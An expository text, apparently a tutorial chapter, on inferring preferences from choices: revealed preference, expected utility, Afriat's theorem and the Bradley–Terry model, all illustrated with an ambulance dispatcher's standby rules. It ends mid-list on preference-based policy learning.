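# Learning preferences over behaviours from choices, and completing them for use in design

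## Behaviours, choices and preferences

Preference learning is the study of how to infer what a person wants from what they choose. Economists, decision theorists and computer scientists all work on it, and one reason is design. A designer who writes a plan, a set of instructions or a program to act for another person should make it act in the way that person would like best. This requires a ranking of all the ways it could behave, but the designer usually has only a record of some choices, in which some pairs of behaviours were never compared. The designer therefore has a problem of inference, which is to find the ranking behind the choices, and a problem of completion, which is to decide what to do about the pairs that were never compared.

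Suppose a dispatcher has one ambulance for two districts, north and south, and asks a designer for a standby rule, which sets where the ambulance waits between calls. A shift can end in four ways. The ambulance reaches both districts in time (outcome a), only the north (b), only the south (c), or neither (d). In past choices, the dispatcher has preferred a to both b and c, and both b and c to d, but has never had to choose between b and c.

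### Policies and trajectories

"Behaviour" can mean the plan that an agent follows or the course of events that results, so the two need separate names. An agent is whoever or whatever carries out the plan. A policy is a complete plan, with an instruction for every situation that could arise; game theorists call it a strategy. A trajectory is one full record of what the agent did and what happened. For example, "wait north" is a policy, so it has to include an instruction for a night when a flood closes the only bridge, even if no flood ever comes. A call-by-call log of a single shift is a trajectory.

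Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, give a formal version for problems that last a fixed number of steps, T. The agent starts with an observation, then at each step takes an action and receives a new observation. A history h is the sequence of observations and actions so far, and a trajectory is a history that has run to step T. A policy π attaches to every history a probability for each available action. It may therefore randomise, and it may depend on everything that has happened. The environment consists of a probability ρ₀ for each first observation, and a probability ρ for each later observation given the history and the latest action. Writing o for observations and x for actions, the probability of a whole trajectory is a product in which environment and policy take turns:

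ρ₀(o₀) · π(x₀ | h₀) · ρ(o₁ | h₀, x₀) · π(x₁ | h₁) · ρ(o₂ | h₁, x₁) · …

Suppose the first call comes from the north with probability 1/2, the policy then sends the ambulance with probability 1, and the road is clear with probability 4/5. The short trajectory "northern call, drive, clear road" then has probability 1/2 × 1 × 4/5 = 2/5. Calculating the probability of every trajectory in this way gives D^π, the probability distribution over trajectories that the policy induces. Decision theorists call such a distribution a lottery, with trajectories as the prizes.

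Some definitions are narrower. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), a policy's action probabilities depend only on the current state, so past events can affect them only if the state records those events. An ambulance policy of this kind could not avoid sending a crew because it had already made three long drives, unless the state included the number of long drives each crew had made.

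A shift has far too many possible trajectories to list. The dispatcher, though, cares only about how the shift ends, so the designer can add up the probabilities of all the trajectories that end in a, and likewise for b, c and d. Three standby rules are on offer:

| Standby rule | a: both districts | b: only north | c: only south | d: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait north | .30 | .50 | 0 | .20 |
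| Wait south | .30 | 0 | .50 | .20 |
| Wait between | .32 | .22 | .22 | .24 |

Waiting between the districts gives the best chance of reaching both and also the worst chance of reaching neither.

Treating the table as a full description of the three rules assumes that a person's view of a policy depends only on the lottery it induces. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) makes this assumption. For tasks with no fixed end, it compares lotteries over the first n steps, and counts one policy as at least as good as another if its lottery is at least as good from some n onwards. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) relies on the same assumption when it connects rankings of policies to classical utility theory. The assumption is natural for ambulances, but it implies that two rules are equally good if they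 differ only in situations of probability zero. Somebody who cares what an agent would have done in those situations will reject it.

### Preference relations

A person's preference relation is the set of statements of the form "this is at least as good as that" that the person accepts. For any two options L and M, there are two such statements. If the person accepts that L is at least as good as M (written L ≽ M) but rejects the reverse, L is strictly better than M (L ≻ M). If the person accepts both, they are indifferent between L and M, which are then equally good (L ~ M). If the person accepts neither, L and M are incomparable.

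A preference is complete if it ranks every pair of behaviours, possibly as equally good, and partial if it leaves some pairs unranked. The dispatcher's record is partial. It contains a ≻ b, a ≻ c, b ≻ d and c ≻ d, from which a ≻ d follows, but it doesn't rank b against c.

Bowling and colleagues warn against treating that silence as a tie. They contrast being equally satisfied with an apple and a banana with having no preference at all, as some philosophers say of virtues like justice and mercy. To see why the difference matters, let b⁺ be the same as b except that the ambulance gets to the northern patient a minute sooner, which the dispatcher counts as an improvement. If b and c are equally good, then b⁺ must be better than c, since anything better than one of two equally good behaviours is better than the other. If b and c are incomparable, b⁺ and c may well be incomparable too. A designer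 who records a tie therefore attributes to the dispatcher a preference for b⁺ over c that the dispatcher never expressed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* distinguishes three kinds of incompleteness, any of which could leave a pair unranked. In the first, the person has a settled ranking that observation or reflection would reveal, so there is exactly one way to fill the gap. In the second, there are several ways to fill it, and it is undetermined which the person would arrive at. In the third, nothing will fill it, as when someone cannot rank the death of two acquaintances against the death of a friend. The dispatcher could be in any of these positions with regard to b and c. The record looks the same in each, so the lack of a ranking in the designer's data is only weak evidence that the dispatcher has no ranking of them.

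There is also a dispute about whether preferences can have gaps. On one view, popular among economists, a preference is just a pattern of choice. Preferences are then complete, because a person who must choose will choose something. On the other view, a preference is a judgement that one option is better, and the judgement explains the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reports that most philosophers and decision theorists hold this second view, and that many of them think rationality does not require a judgement about every pair. Most do require, following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, that it be possible to fill the gaps without breaking any other requirement of rationality. A completion of a partial preference keeps all its rankings and adds the missing ones. The preference over the four endings of the dispatcher's shift has three completions: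 b above c, c above b, or a tie.

Gaps in a preference ranking are often harmless. Someone who knows which of five objects is best can choose it without ranking the other four. The dispatcher needs to know more than that a is the best ending, because none of the three rules guarantees it. Under each rule, at least one of b and c has a real chance of occurring.

### From rankings to numbers

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that better options get higher numbers. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preference is complete and transitive (transitive meaning that L ≽ M and M ≽ N imply L ≽ N). The numbers are ordinal, meaning that only their order matters, so any relabelling that keeps the order represents the same preference.

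Ordinal numbers record only the order of a person's preferences, so their averages can't be used to rank gambles. Suppose one gamble gives even chances of options numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble ranks higher. Renumbering the top option from 5 to 10 keeps the options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which ranks the second gamble higher even though nothing about the person has changed.

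Evaluating a gamble requires a measure of how far apart the options are, and we can get one by asking about gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with holidays. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and are indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on your preference scale. Its value is 3/4 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5.

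This works only for people whose preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. In these axioms, L, M and N are lotteries, here distributions over trajectories, and pL + (1 − p)N is the lottery that runs L with probability p and N otherwise.

1. **Completeness.** For all L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
2. **Transitivity.** If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
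3. **Independence.** For all L, M and N and every p strictly between 0 and 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.
4. **Continuity.** If L ≽ M ≽ N, then for some p from 0 to 1, pL + (1 − p)N ~ M.

The theorem is that a preference over lotteries on finitely many outcomes satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that L ≽ M exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under L as under M. The function is unique up to scale and zero point, which means that the functions representing the preference in this way are exactly those of the form αu + β, with α positive and β any real number. A statement such as "the step from d to b is twice the step from b to a" is therefore meaningful on its own, while "b is worth 7" is meaningful only once the scale and zero point are fixed.

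The proof constructs the utilities directly. We assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. By continuity, every outcome in between has a break-even chance p, at which the person is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. We use p as the outcome's utility. By independence, we can replace each prize in a lottery with its break-even gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single overall chance of getting the best outcome instead of the worst. This chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the person prefers it to be higher.

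The most famous counterexample is to independence and comes from the economist Maurice Allais. One of a hundred tickets is drawn at random. A safe option pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn. A risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the safe option. But if tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under both options, many people take the risky one. Independence rules out this switch, because both options changed in the same way. Yet the people who switch do not seem foolish, since a slightly higher risk of getting nothing is easier to bear when that risk is already high.

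A planner whose preferences violate independence may have no optimal policy. Colaço Carr and colleagues call a policy optimal if no other policy has a better lottery from any reachable history, and they construct a complete and transitive preference for which no such policy exists. In their two-step problem, an action is ranked as bad at the outset but as good after one particular history, so whatever the agent plans for that history is wrong either at the outset or once the history has occurred. They also prove that, given completeness and transitivity, half of the independence axiom is enough to rule out such cases. L ≽ M must imply the same ranking when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery, but the converse need not hold. For example, suppose a person prefers no chance of some disaster to any chance of it, and compares options that carry some chance of it by that chance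 alone. These preferences satisfy this half but violate the full axiom, because mixing the same chance of disaster into a good option and a better one makes them tie.

Continuity fails for anyone with a strict order of priorities. For example, a dispatcher might care about fuel only as a tie-breaker between equal chances of reaching patients. Reaching everyone with little fuel is then better than reaching everyone with a lot of fuel, which is better than reaching no one. The low-fuel option is better than the high-fuel one if both are certain to reach everyone, but any chance of reaching no one, however small, makes it worse, so no probability makes the two equally good. Similarly, people sometimes say that no chance of death is worth $10. The Encyclopedia replies that they would cross a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill, despite the small risk of being killed.

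Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it "very dubious" whether an idealisation that includes the completeness axiom is appropriate, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recall in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. Robert Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed a parallel theory without it. A common approach since then replaces the single utility function with a set of them. L ≽ M holds when every function in the set gives L at least as high an expected value as M, and L and M are incomparable when some functions give L the higher value and others give it to M. McCarthy and colleagues show that with finitely many outcomes, as in the ambulance case, a reflexive and transitive preference can be represented by such a set if it satisfies independence and a suitable form of continuity. In much larger spaces of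 lotteries, the same conditions do not always guarantee such a representation.

### The designer's task

The designer's problem is now easy to state. Among the available policies, find the one with the highest expected utility, the sum over trajectories of D^π(trajectory) × u(trajectory), where u belongs to the person the policy is for. Bowling and colleagues separate the case in which the agent pursues its own goals from the case in which someone else holds the goals and the agent merely acts on them. Design is the latter kind. The ambulance crew need not share the dispatcher's preferences, or even know them, so long as the rule they follow reflects them. (Whether a sum of step-by-step rewards can express those preferences is a further question.)

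In the ambulance case the designer knows D^π for each rule, or at least the part that the table records, but does not know u. The theorem leaves the scale and zero point free, so we can set u(a) = 1 and u(d) = 0. The expected utility of waiting north is then .30 + .50·u(b), and the other two rules have similar formulas in u(b) and u(c). Here u(b) is the probability at which the dispatcher would be indifferent between b for certain and a gamble that gives a with that probability and d otherwise. No one has ever offered the dispatcher that choice. The past choices were between endings, and they show only that u(b) and u(c) lie strictly between 0 and 1, not which is larger.

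## Inferring a ranking from consistent choices

A record of choices consists of menus and picks. A menu is the set of options a person could choose from on one occasion, and the pick is the option they took. Economists call inferring preferences from picks "revealed preference", an approach Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. It assumes that the person knew what was on the menu and did not prefer any other option on it to the one they picked.

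### From menus to a ranking

Suppose the dispatcher marks every acceptable option on each menu, possibly more than one. We write x R y, meaning x is at least as good as y, if the dispatcher marked x on some menu that also contained y. We write x P y, meaning x is strictly better than y, if the dispatcher marked x but not y on some menu containing both. If x R y and y R z, then x must be at least as good as z, even if no menu contained both. Adding every ranking that follows from such chains gives the transitive closure of R.

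For example, the dispatcher has to schedule a crew's meal break early, midway or late in the shift, and on different days the roster leaves only two of these times open. Here are two possible records:

| Menu | Marked in record A | Marked in record B |
|---|---|---|
| early, midway | early | early |
| midway, late | midway | midway |
| early, late | early | late |

Record A gives the ranking early, midway, late. We did not need the last menu to get it, because early R midway and midway R late put early above late. In record B, the same two choices put early above late, but the last choice puts late above early. The contradiction appears only when we combine all three choices.

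The economist Marcel Richter turned this into a general test in 1966, and *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) credits him as the first to solve the problem for arbitrary options. His condition, congruence, rules out any chain x₁ R x₂ R … R x_K with x_K P x₁. Richter proved that the record satisfies congruence if and only if some complete and transitive preference makes the marked options on each menu exactly the best ones there. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) points out that the result holds for options of any kind, so it covers endings, policies and meal breaks.

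If a ranking explains the choices, each option in a chain x₁ R x₂ R … R x_K is at least as good as the next, so x₁ is at least as good as x_K. This rules out x_K P x₁, which would make x_K strictly better than x₁, so congruence holds. Conversely, if congruence holds, the transitive closure of R never reverses a strict ranking, and a theorem on extending orders shows that the missing rankings can be added.

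Congruence allows ties, but a tie on one menu can restrict choices on others. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) states the condition as follows: if a chain of R's leads from x to y, and the person marks y on a menu that contains x, the person must mark x there too. Suppose the dispatcher marks both options on a menu of early and midway, but only midway on a menu of midway and late. Then early must be at least as good as midway, which is strictly better than late, so the dispatcher can mark only early on a menu of early and late.

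If the transitive closure of the record does not rank x at least as good as y, some complete preference fits the record and ranks y strictly above x. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) makes this point about purchases, and the same reasoning applies to menus. The dispatcher's record of endings contains no chain from b (the ambulance reaches only the north) to c (only the south), or from c to b, so all three completions fit it.

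### When we see only one pick

People rarely mark every acceptable option. When the dispatcher schedules one break, we do not know whether another time would have done just as well. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) therefore distinguishes two ways in which a preference can fit a record. It weakly rationalises the record if each pick is at least as good as everything else on its menu, so an option the person passed over may be just as good. It strongly rationalises the record if the picks from each menu are exactly the best options on it, so any option not picked from that menu is worse.

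The weak standard alone cannot show that a person lacks a complete and transitive preference, because total indifference weakly rationalises any record. If the dispatcher is indifferent between all three break times, then every pick is among the best available, including the picks in record B.

To get a test, we have to assume that the person strictly prefers some options to others. Suppose the dispatcher always prefers a longer break to a shorter one at the same time of the shift. If the dispatcher picks a late break over an early one that is five minutes longer, the late break is at least as good as the longer early break, which is strictly better than an early break without the extra minutes. The dispatcher therefore can't be indifferent between the late break and the shorter early one. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a general version of this test, due to Nishimura, Ok and Quah. We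 start with an order that the person is known to respect, here "longer is better", and combine it with the rankings that follow from the picks. Some preference that respects the order rationalises the record exactly when the combined rankings contain no cycle with a strict step.

An assumption like this can supply many of the rankings we would otherwise infer from choices. The dispatcher's past choices rank a (both districts) above b and c, and b and c above d (neither). If we assume that it is better to reach an additional district, all of these rankings follow without any choice data. Neither the assumption nor the choices rank b against c.

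### Building a utility from purchases

Shopping data provide strict rankings more easily. If someone buys one bundle of goods when another would have cost less, they could have bought the cheaper bundle plus a little more of everything. So if more is better, the bundle they bought is strictly better than the cheaper one. If the two cost the same, the one they bought is at least as good. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) is the condition that these rankings contain no cycle with a strict step.

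Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises it. (Concave means, roughly, that additional goods are worth less the more one already has.) Write pᵗ for the prices on occasion t and xᵗ for the bundle bought. Afriat's theorem says that GARP holds exactly when we can find a number uᵗ and a positive number λᵗ for each purchase such that, for all s and t,

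uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ)

Here uᵗ is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, λᵗ is the value of an extra unit of money on that occasion, and pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) is how much more bundle s would have cost than bundle t. The inequalities are linear in the unknowns, so a standard linear program can find a solution or show that there is none. Given a solution, this utility fits the data:

U(x) = the smallest, over all t, of uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ)

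Suppose the dispatcher buys extra crew hours, n in the north and s in the south. In May an hour costs 1 in either district, and the dispatcher buys 4 and 4, spending 8. In June an hour in the south costs 2, and the dispatcher buys 4 and 1, spending 6. The June bundle would have cost only 5 in May, so the May bundle is strictly better. The May bundle would have cost 12 in June, which was more than the dispatcher spent, so there is no cycle. The inequalities are

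u(June) ≤ u(May) − 3λ(May)

u(May) ≤ u(June) + 6λ(June)

Dziewulski and colleagues solve such a system by starting with the best bundles and working down. We set u(May) = 0 and λ(May) = 1. The first inequality then allows u(June) to be at most −3, so we set it to −3. With λ(June) = 1, the other inequality holds as well, since 0 ≤ −3 + 6. The utility is

U(n, s) = the smaller of n + s − 8 and n + 2s − 9

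The May bundle scores 0, and every bundle the dispatcher could have afforded in May has n + s ≤ 8, so it scores at most 0. The June bundle scores −3, and every bundle affordable in June has n + 2s ≤ 6, so it scores at most −3. Both purchases are therefore optimal.

Other utilities would fit just as well. If we set λ(June) = 3, the inequalities still hold, and the second expression becomes 3(n + 2s − 6) − 3. But the two utilities can give different rankings of bundles that the dispatcher never bought. With λ(June) = 1, three northern hours and one southern hour score −4, while three southern hours alone score −5. With λ(June) = 3, the scores are −6 and −5, which reverses the ranking. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes, a utility built in this way is also only ordinal, so we can't average its values to evaluate a gamble.

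The theorem also assumes that goods are divisible. Suppose the dispatcher can hire only whole crews. A northern crew costs 3 and a southern crew 2, and the dispatcher hires a northern crew. Later the prices are reversed, and the dispatcher hires a southern crew. Each time the dispatcher could have hired the cheaper crew, so the choices violate GARP. Yet a dispatcher who cares only about the number of crews could make both choices, because the money saved by hiring the cheaper crew would not have bought another.

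### What a choice between policies shows

To evaluate policies, we need choices between gambles. Suppose the dispatcher satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and picks policy π when policy π′ is also available. Then the expected utility of π is at least as high:

Σ [D^π(i) − D^π′(i)] · u(i) ≥ 0, summing over the endings i

We know the probabilities but not the utilities. If we think of a utility function as a point with one coordinate per ending, the points that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, which is the set of points on one side of a plane. Each choice gives another half-space, and the dispatcher's utility function must lie in all of them.

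With u(a) = 1 and u(d) = 0, only u(b) and u(c) are unknown, and each lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the dispatcher picks "wait north" over "wait between". The table of standby rules gives

.30 + .50·u(b) ≥ .32 + .22·u(b) + .22·u(c)

which simplifies to 14·u(b) ≥ 1 + 11·u(c). This choice rules out a little under half of the possible pairs of values. It does not settle which of b and c is better. For example, u(b) = .90 and u(c) = .95 satisfy the inequality. With these values, waiting north scores .75 and waiting between scores about .73, but waiting south scores .775. So the rule that the dispatcher picked might not be the best of the three. If the dispatcher also picks north over south, we can conclude that u(b) ≥ u(c), but many pairs of values remain. In fact, as long as the dispatcher has a strict preference in every pair on offer, any finite number of choices leaves a whole region of utilities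 and not a single one.

Requiring expected utility also makes the consistency test harder to pass. In Allais's example, someone might pick the safe option when tickets 35 to 100 pay $2,400 and the risky one when they pay nothing. No option appears on both menus, so the choices cannot form a cycle. Congruence therefore holds, and a complete and transitive preference fits the choices. But if both preferences are strict, no expected-utility preference fits them, because no utility function lies in both half-spaces.

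### Whether more data would settle the preference

It is natural to hope that the remaining preferences become more and more alike as choices accumulate. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, a later version of their paper, prove that this happens under certain conditions. An experimenter offers a person one pair of options after another. After each pick, the experimenter selects any preference that weakly rationalises the picks so far, from a fixed class of preferences that are complete and continuous. (Continuity here means that if x is not at least as good as y, the same holds for options close enough to x and y.) The theorem has three assumptions:

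1. The set of options is mathematically well behaved (locally compact, separable and completely metrizable). The set of all lotteries over a finite number of endings qualifies.
2. The class of preferences is closed, so that if preferences in the class converge to another preference, that one is in the class too. Every preference in the class must also be locally strict. This means that whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options as close as we like to x and y of which the one near x is strictly better than the one near y.
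3. The options used in the experiment come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the experimenter eventually offers every pair of them.

If some preference in the class fits the picks at every stage, the experimenter's estimates converge to a single preference, whichever fitting preference the experimenter selects each time. If the person chooses according to a preference in the class, the estimates converge to that preference.

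This result is surprisingly strong, given that weak rationalisation treats every pick as a possible tie. Local strictness makes the result possible. It rules out total indifference, which could otherwise explain every choice, and for any two different locally strict preferences, some pair in the experiment will eventually distinguish between them.

Recovery can fail if the class is not closed. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, the person always prefers the larger number, and the class contains every locally strict preference. The experimenter asks about many numbers, but never about 0 itself. A utility that falls linearly from 1 at the option 0 to 0 at the option 1/k, then rises linearly to 1 at the option 1, can still fit the person's choices. If the experimenter has asked only about .2, .5 and .9, for example, this utility with k = 10 fits every choice because it rises throughout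 that range. But it ranks 0 joint best, while the person ranks it worst. Asking about smaller numbers doesn't help, because the experimenter can always choose a larger k. In the limit as k grows, 0 is tied with every other option, and the experimenter never learns that it is the worst. This limit isn't locally strict, so the class is not closed.

Chambers and colleagues show a worse failure in their earlier version. For bundles of goods within fixed limits, whatever the person's continuous preference, there are continuous preferences that strongly rationalise the picks at every stage yet converge to total indifference. One remedy is to consider only preferences under which more is better. Another is to assume expected utility, since the class of all expected-utility preferences other than total indifference satisfies the second assumption.

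The ambulance designer can use this last result only by asking many more questions than the three standby rules provide, since three rules make only three pairs. The dispatcher would have to choose between lotteries over the four endings that no existing rule produces. Under expected utility, these lotteries can all come from a small region, as long as they cover it densely and the probabilities of all the endings can vary independently within it, apart from having to sum to 1.

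### Inconsistent choices

Real choices often contain cycles, and a pass-or-fail test doesn't distinguish a small slip from a serious inconsistency. Afriat proposed a measure for purchases, now usually called the critical cost efficiency index. It uses a number e between 0 and 1. A purchase counts as evidence that the chosen bundle ranks above another only if the other bundle would have cost no more than e times what the person spent. Lowering e removes rankings, and eventually the cycles disappear. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) defines the index as the supremum of the values of e at which the data satisfy GARP, so the cycles are gone at any e below it.

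Suppose the dispatcher buys 8 northern and 2 southern hours when both cost 1, spending 10. A bundle of 2 and 7 would have cost 9. Later, when southern hours cost 2, the dispatcher buys 2 and 7, spending 16, although 8 and 2 would have cost 12. The two choices imply that each bundle is strictly better than the other. For any e below .9, the first purchase no longer implies that 8 and 2 is better than 2 and 7, so the cycle disappears. The index is therefore .9, and we can describe the dispatcher as having a consistent preference but wasting up to a tenth of the budget. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) shows that passing the weakened test at level e is equivalent to having a well-behaved utility function that is maximised to that degree of efficiency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that an index of 1 does not quite guarantee consistency,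 because GARP can still fail if some bundle cost exactly as much as the one the person bought.

Meal breaks and standby rules have no prices, so there is no budget to shrink. For choices between pairs, Chambers and colleagues instead select the preference in the class that contradicts the fewest picks. They prove that this estimate also converges to the person's preference if the person sometimes errs at random but is more likely than not to pick the better option.

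Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested consistency on a large scale in *Who Is (More) Rational?*. Their sample was 1,182 households in the Netherlands, according to the blog post *Who is rational?* (2011). Each participant made 25 decisions, dividing tokens between two accounts along a budget line that a computer drew at random. Consistency scores varied markedly within and between socioeconomic groups. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth on average, and this association held after the researchers controlled for a range of other differences. This is some evidence that the scores measure something that matters outside the laboratory, though it doesn't show that consistency makes people wealthier.

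Someone can get a perfect score while making choices that almost anyone would call mistakes. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example in which two states of the world are equally likely, and a unit of money costs 2 if it pays out in the first state and 1 if it pays out in the second. Someone buys one unit for the first state. For the same price, they could have bought two units for the second state, with the same chance of winning and twice the prize. They still count as perfectly consistent, because a single purchase can't violate GARP.

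### Belief and choice

So far we have assumed that people know what they are choosing between. Critics of revealed preference, from Amartya Sen in the 1970s to the philosopher Daniel Hausman more recently, deny that choices alone can show what someone prefers. Hausman's main argument is that choice depends on belief as well as preference. Suppose two dispatchers send an ambulance by the long road. One prefers the long road. The other prefers the bridge but wrongly believes it is closed. They make the same choice with opposite preferences, so we can't tell what either prefers without knowing what they believe.

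None of the tests above will detect a false belief that stays the same. A dispatcher who believes all year that the bridge is closed will consistently choose the long road. A designer who interprets those choices as a preference for the long road will write a policy that sends ambulances that way even when the bridge is open.

False beliefs about probabilities cause the same kind of error. Suppose u(b) = .1 and u(c) = .3, so that waiting south is the best of the three standby rules. The dispatcher thinks that waiting between the districts gives a .25 chance of reaching both, when the true chance is .32, and a correspondingly higher chance of reaching neither. By the dispatcher's figures, waiting north scores .35 and waiting between scores about .34, so the dispatcher picks north over between. The designer uses the true figures and concludes that 14·u(b) ≥ 1 + 11·u(c). The dispatcher's actual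 utilities violate this inequality, since 1.4 is less than 4.3, so the designer has wrongly ruled them out, and observing further choices cannot bring them back.

Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) accepts that beliefs matter but puts them in the description of the options. The dispatcher who thinks the bridge is closed did not choose the long road in preference to the bridge, because the dispatcher did not see the bridge as an option. We need some mental facts to say what the options were, but given those options, a preference can still be just a pattern of actual or hypothetical choice.

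Hausman replies that this gives up much of what made the approach attractive. The two dispatchers now count as making different choices, although an observer would see no difference between them. Economists would have to find out what people believe, and he argues that we infer people's beliefs partly from what we think they want. He also doubts that hypothetical choices are purely behavioural. If we say that someone would choose the bridge if they believed it was open, we attribute to them a disposition that depends on a belief, and he regards such a disposition as a preference in the ordinary mental sense.

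Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers a different complaint, that a pattern of choices can't explain the choices that make it up. She argues that the complaint relies on a mistaken view of explanation, and that revealed preference theory should be judged by how well it unifies what people do.

A designer does not need to settle what preferences are, because Thoma and Hausman agree that the menu has to be described as the person saw it. This is usually easy in a laboratory, as in the Dutch study, where participants could see the budget line when they chose. A working dispatcher's log shows where the ambulance went, but not which roads the dispatcher thought were open or how likely a second call seemed. The designer has to find this out separately, or offer the choice again with the probabilities stated.

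## Learning from noisy comparisons and demonstrations

Suppose the dispatcher chooses between an early and a midway meal break on ten days, and picks the early one on seven. The tests described so far let us conclude only that the two times are equally good or that the dispatcher is inconsistent. A more natural reading is that the dispatcher slightly prefers the early break and sometimes picks the other through haste or inattention. To reach that conclusion, we need a model of error, which gives the probability of each pick for any preference the dispatcher might have.

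### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the best-known model of this kind in 1952. If a person's utilities for two options are u(x) and u(y), the probability that they pick x over y is

P(x over y) = exp u(x) / [exp u(x) + exp u(y)] = 1 / (1 + exp[u(y) − u(x)])

The choice probabilities depend only on the gap between the two utilities. With no gap, the person picks each option half the time. They pick the better option 73% of the time when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

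We can derive the formula by supposing that the person adds random noise to each utility every time they choose, then picks the option with the higher total. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, explain that the model depends on the distribution of the noise. Gumbel noise gives the Bradley–Terry formula, also called the logit model, while Gaussian noise gives a similar curve called the probit.

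We estimate the utilities by finding those that make the record most probable. The probability of the record under given utilities is called their likelihood. If the dispatcher's errors on different days are independent, and p is the probability of picking the early break, the likelihood of seven early picks in a particular order is p⁷(1 − p)³. This is highest at p = .7, which corresponds to a utility gap of ln(.7/.3), or about .85. This estimate makes the record only about 2.3 times as probable as a gap of zero does (.0022 against .0010), so ten days are weak evidence that the dispatcher has any preference between the two times.

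The model turns frequencies into strengths of preference. If the dispatcher picks early over midway 73% of the time, and midway over late 73% of the time, each gap is 1. The gap between early and late must then be 2, so the model predicts that the dispatcher will pick early over late 88% of the time, which we can check.

The person's error rate sets the unit in which we measure the gaps between options. If two dispatchers have the same preferences but one is more careful, the careful one will pick the better option more often and appear to have larger gaps. We can represent care separately by multiplying the gap by a coefficient β, which is higher for more careful people. From the record of choices, we can then infer only the product of β and the gap, unless something else fixes the scale.

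For the standby rules, we fixed the scale by setting u(a) = 1 for reaching both districts and u(d) = 0 for reaching neither. Without noise, picking "wait north" over "wait between" ruled out every pair of values for u(b) and u(c) on one side of a line. With noise, it only makes those pairs less likely. With β = 10, if u(b) = .1 and u(c) = .3, waiting north scores .350 and waiting between scores .408, so the dispatcher would still pick north 36% of the time. If u(b) = .9 and u(c) = .5, the dispatcher would pick north 77% of the time. One pick of north therefore roughly doubles the odds of the second pair over the first, and ten such picks multiply them by about 2,000.

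### When the error model is wrong

The main danger, as those ten picks show, is that the model can become very confident of something false. In the earlier example of a false belief, the dispatcher's utilities were .1 and .3, and the dispatcher picked north because of a mistake about the probabilities. Someone with that belief makes the same mistake every time, but the model treats ten repetitions of it as ten independent pieces of evidence. Wirth (2017), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, calls noise the most substantial problem in working with human preferences. A longer record averages out random noise, but not a systematic error like the dispatcher's.

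Errors can also be random without following the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap grows. Someone who answers at random 10% of the time, and otherwise always picks the better option, will be right 95% of the time however large the gap is. If we fit the model to this person's choices between neighbouring break times, each gap comes out at 2.9. The model then predicts that they will choose early over late 99.7% of the time, but the true figure is still 95%. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) allow for such errors by including a 10% chance of a random answer in the model.

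A person who never errs causes a different problem. If the dispatcher always picks a over d, a larger gap always makes the record more probable, so the best estimate is infinite. The designer therefore adds a penalty for large values, or a prior distribution that makes them unlikely, and the estimated gap then depends heavily on the penalty or prior.

More fundamentally, people may choose consistently because a comparison is easy, even when little is at stake. Behaviour b⁺ is the same as b (reaching only the north) except that the ambulance arrives a minute sooner. Suppose the dispatcher picks b⁺ over b 99% of the time, since nobody would want the ambulance to be later, and also picks b over d 99% of the time. Both gaps in fitted utility are then 4.6. If we use these utilities to evaluate gambles, the dispatcher should be indifferent between b for certain and an even chance of b⁺ or d, which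 means accepting a 50% risk of reaching nobody for a 50% chance of saving one minute. A designer who needs to evaluate gambles should therefore ask about gambles, and apply the error model to differences in expected utility.

### Learning a policy through repeated comparisons

With three standby rules, the designer can list every option. With a robot or a large ambulance service, the number of possible policies is astronomical, and most of them are too bad to be worth asking about. Preference-based policy learning deals with this by alternating between learning what the person wants and finding policies that provide it. One round goes as follows:

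1. Run the current policy, with some random variation, to produce trajectories.
2. Show the person pairs of trajectories and ask which is better.
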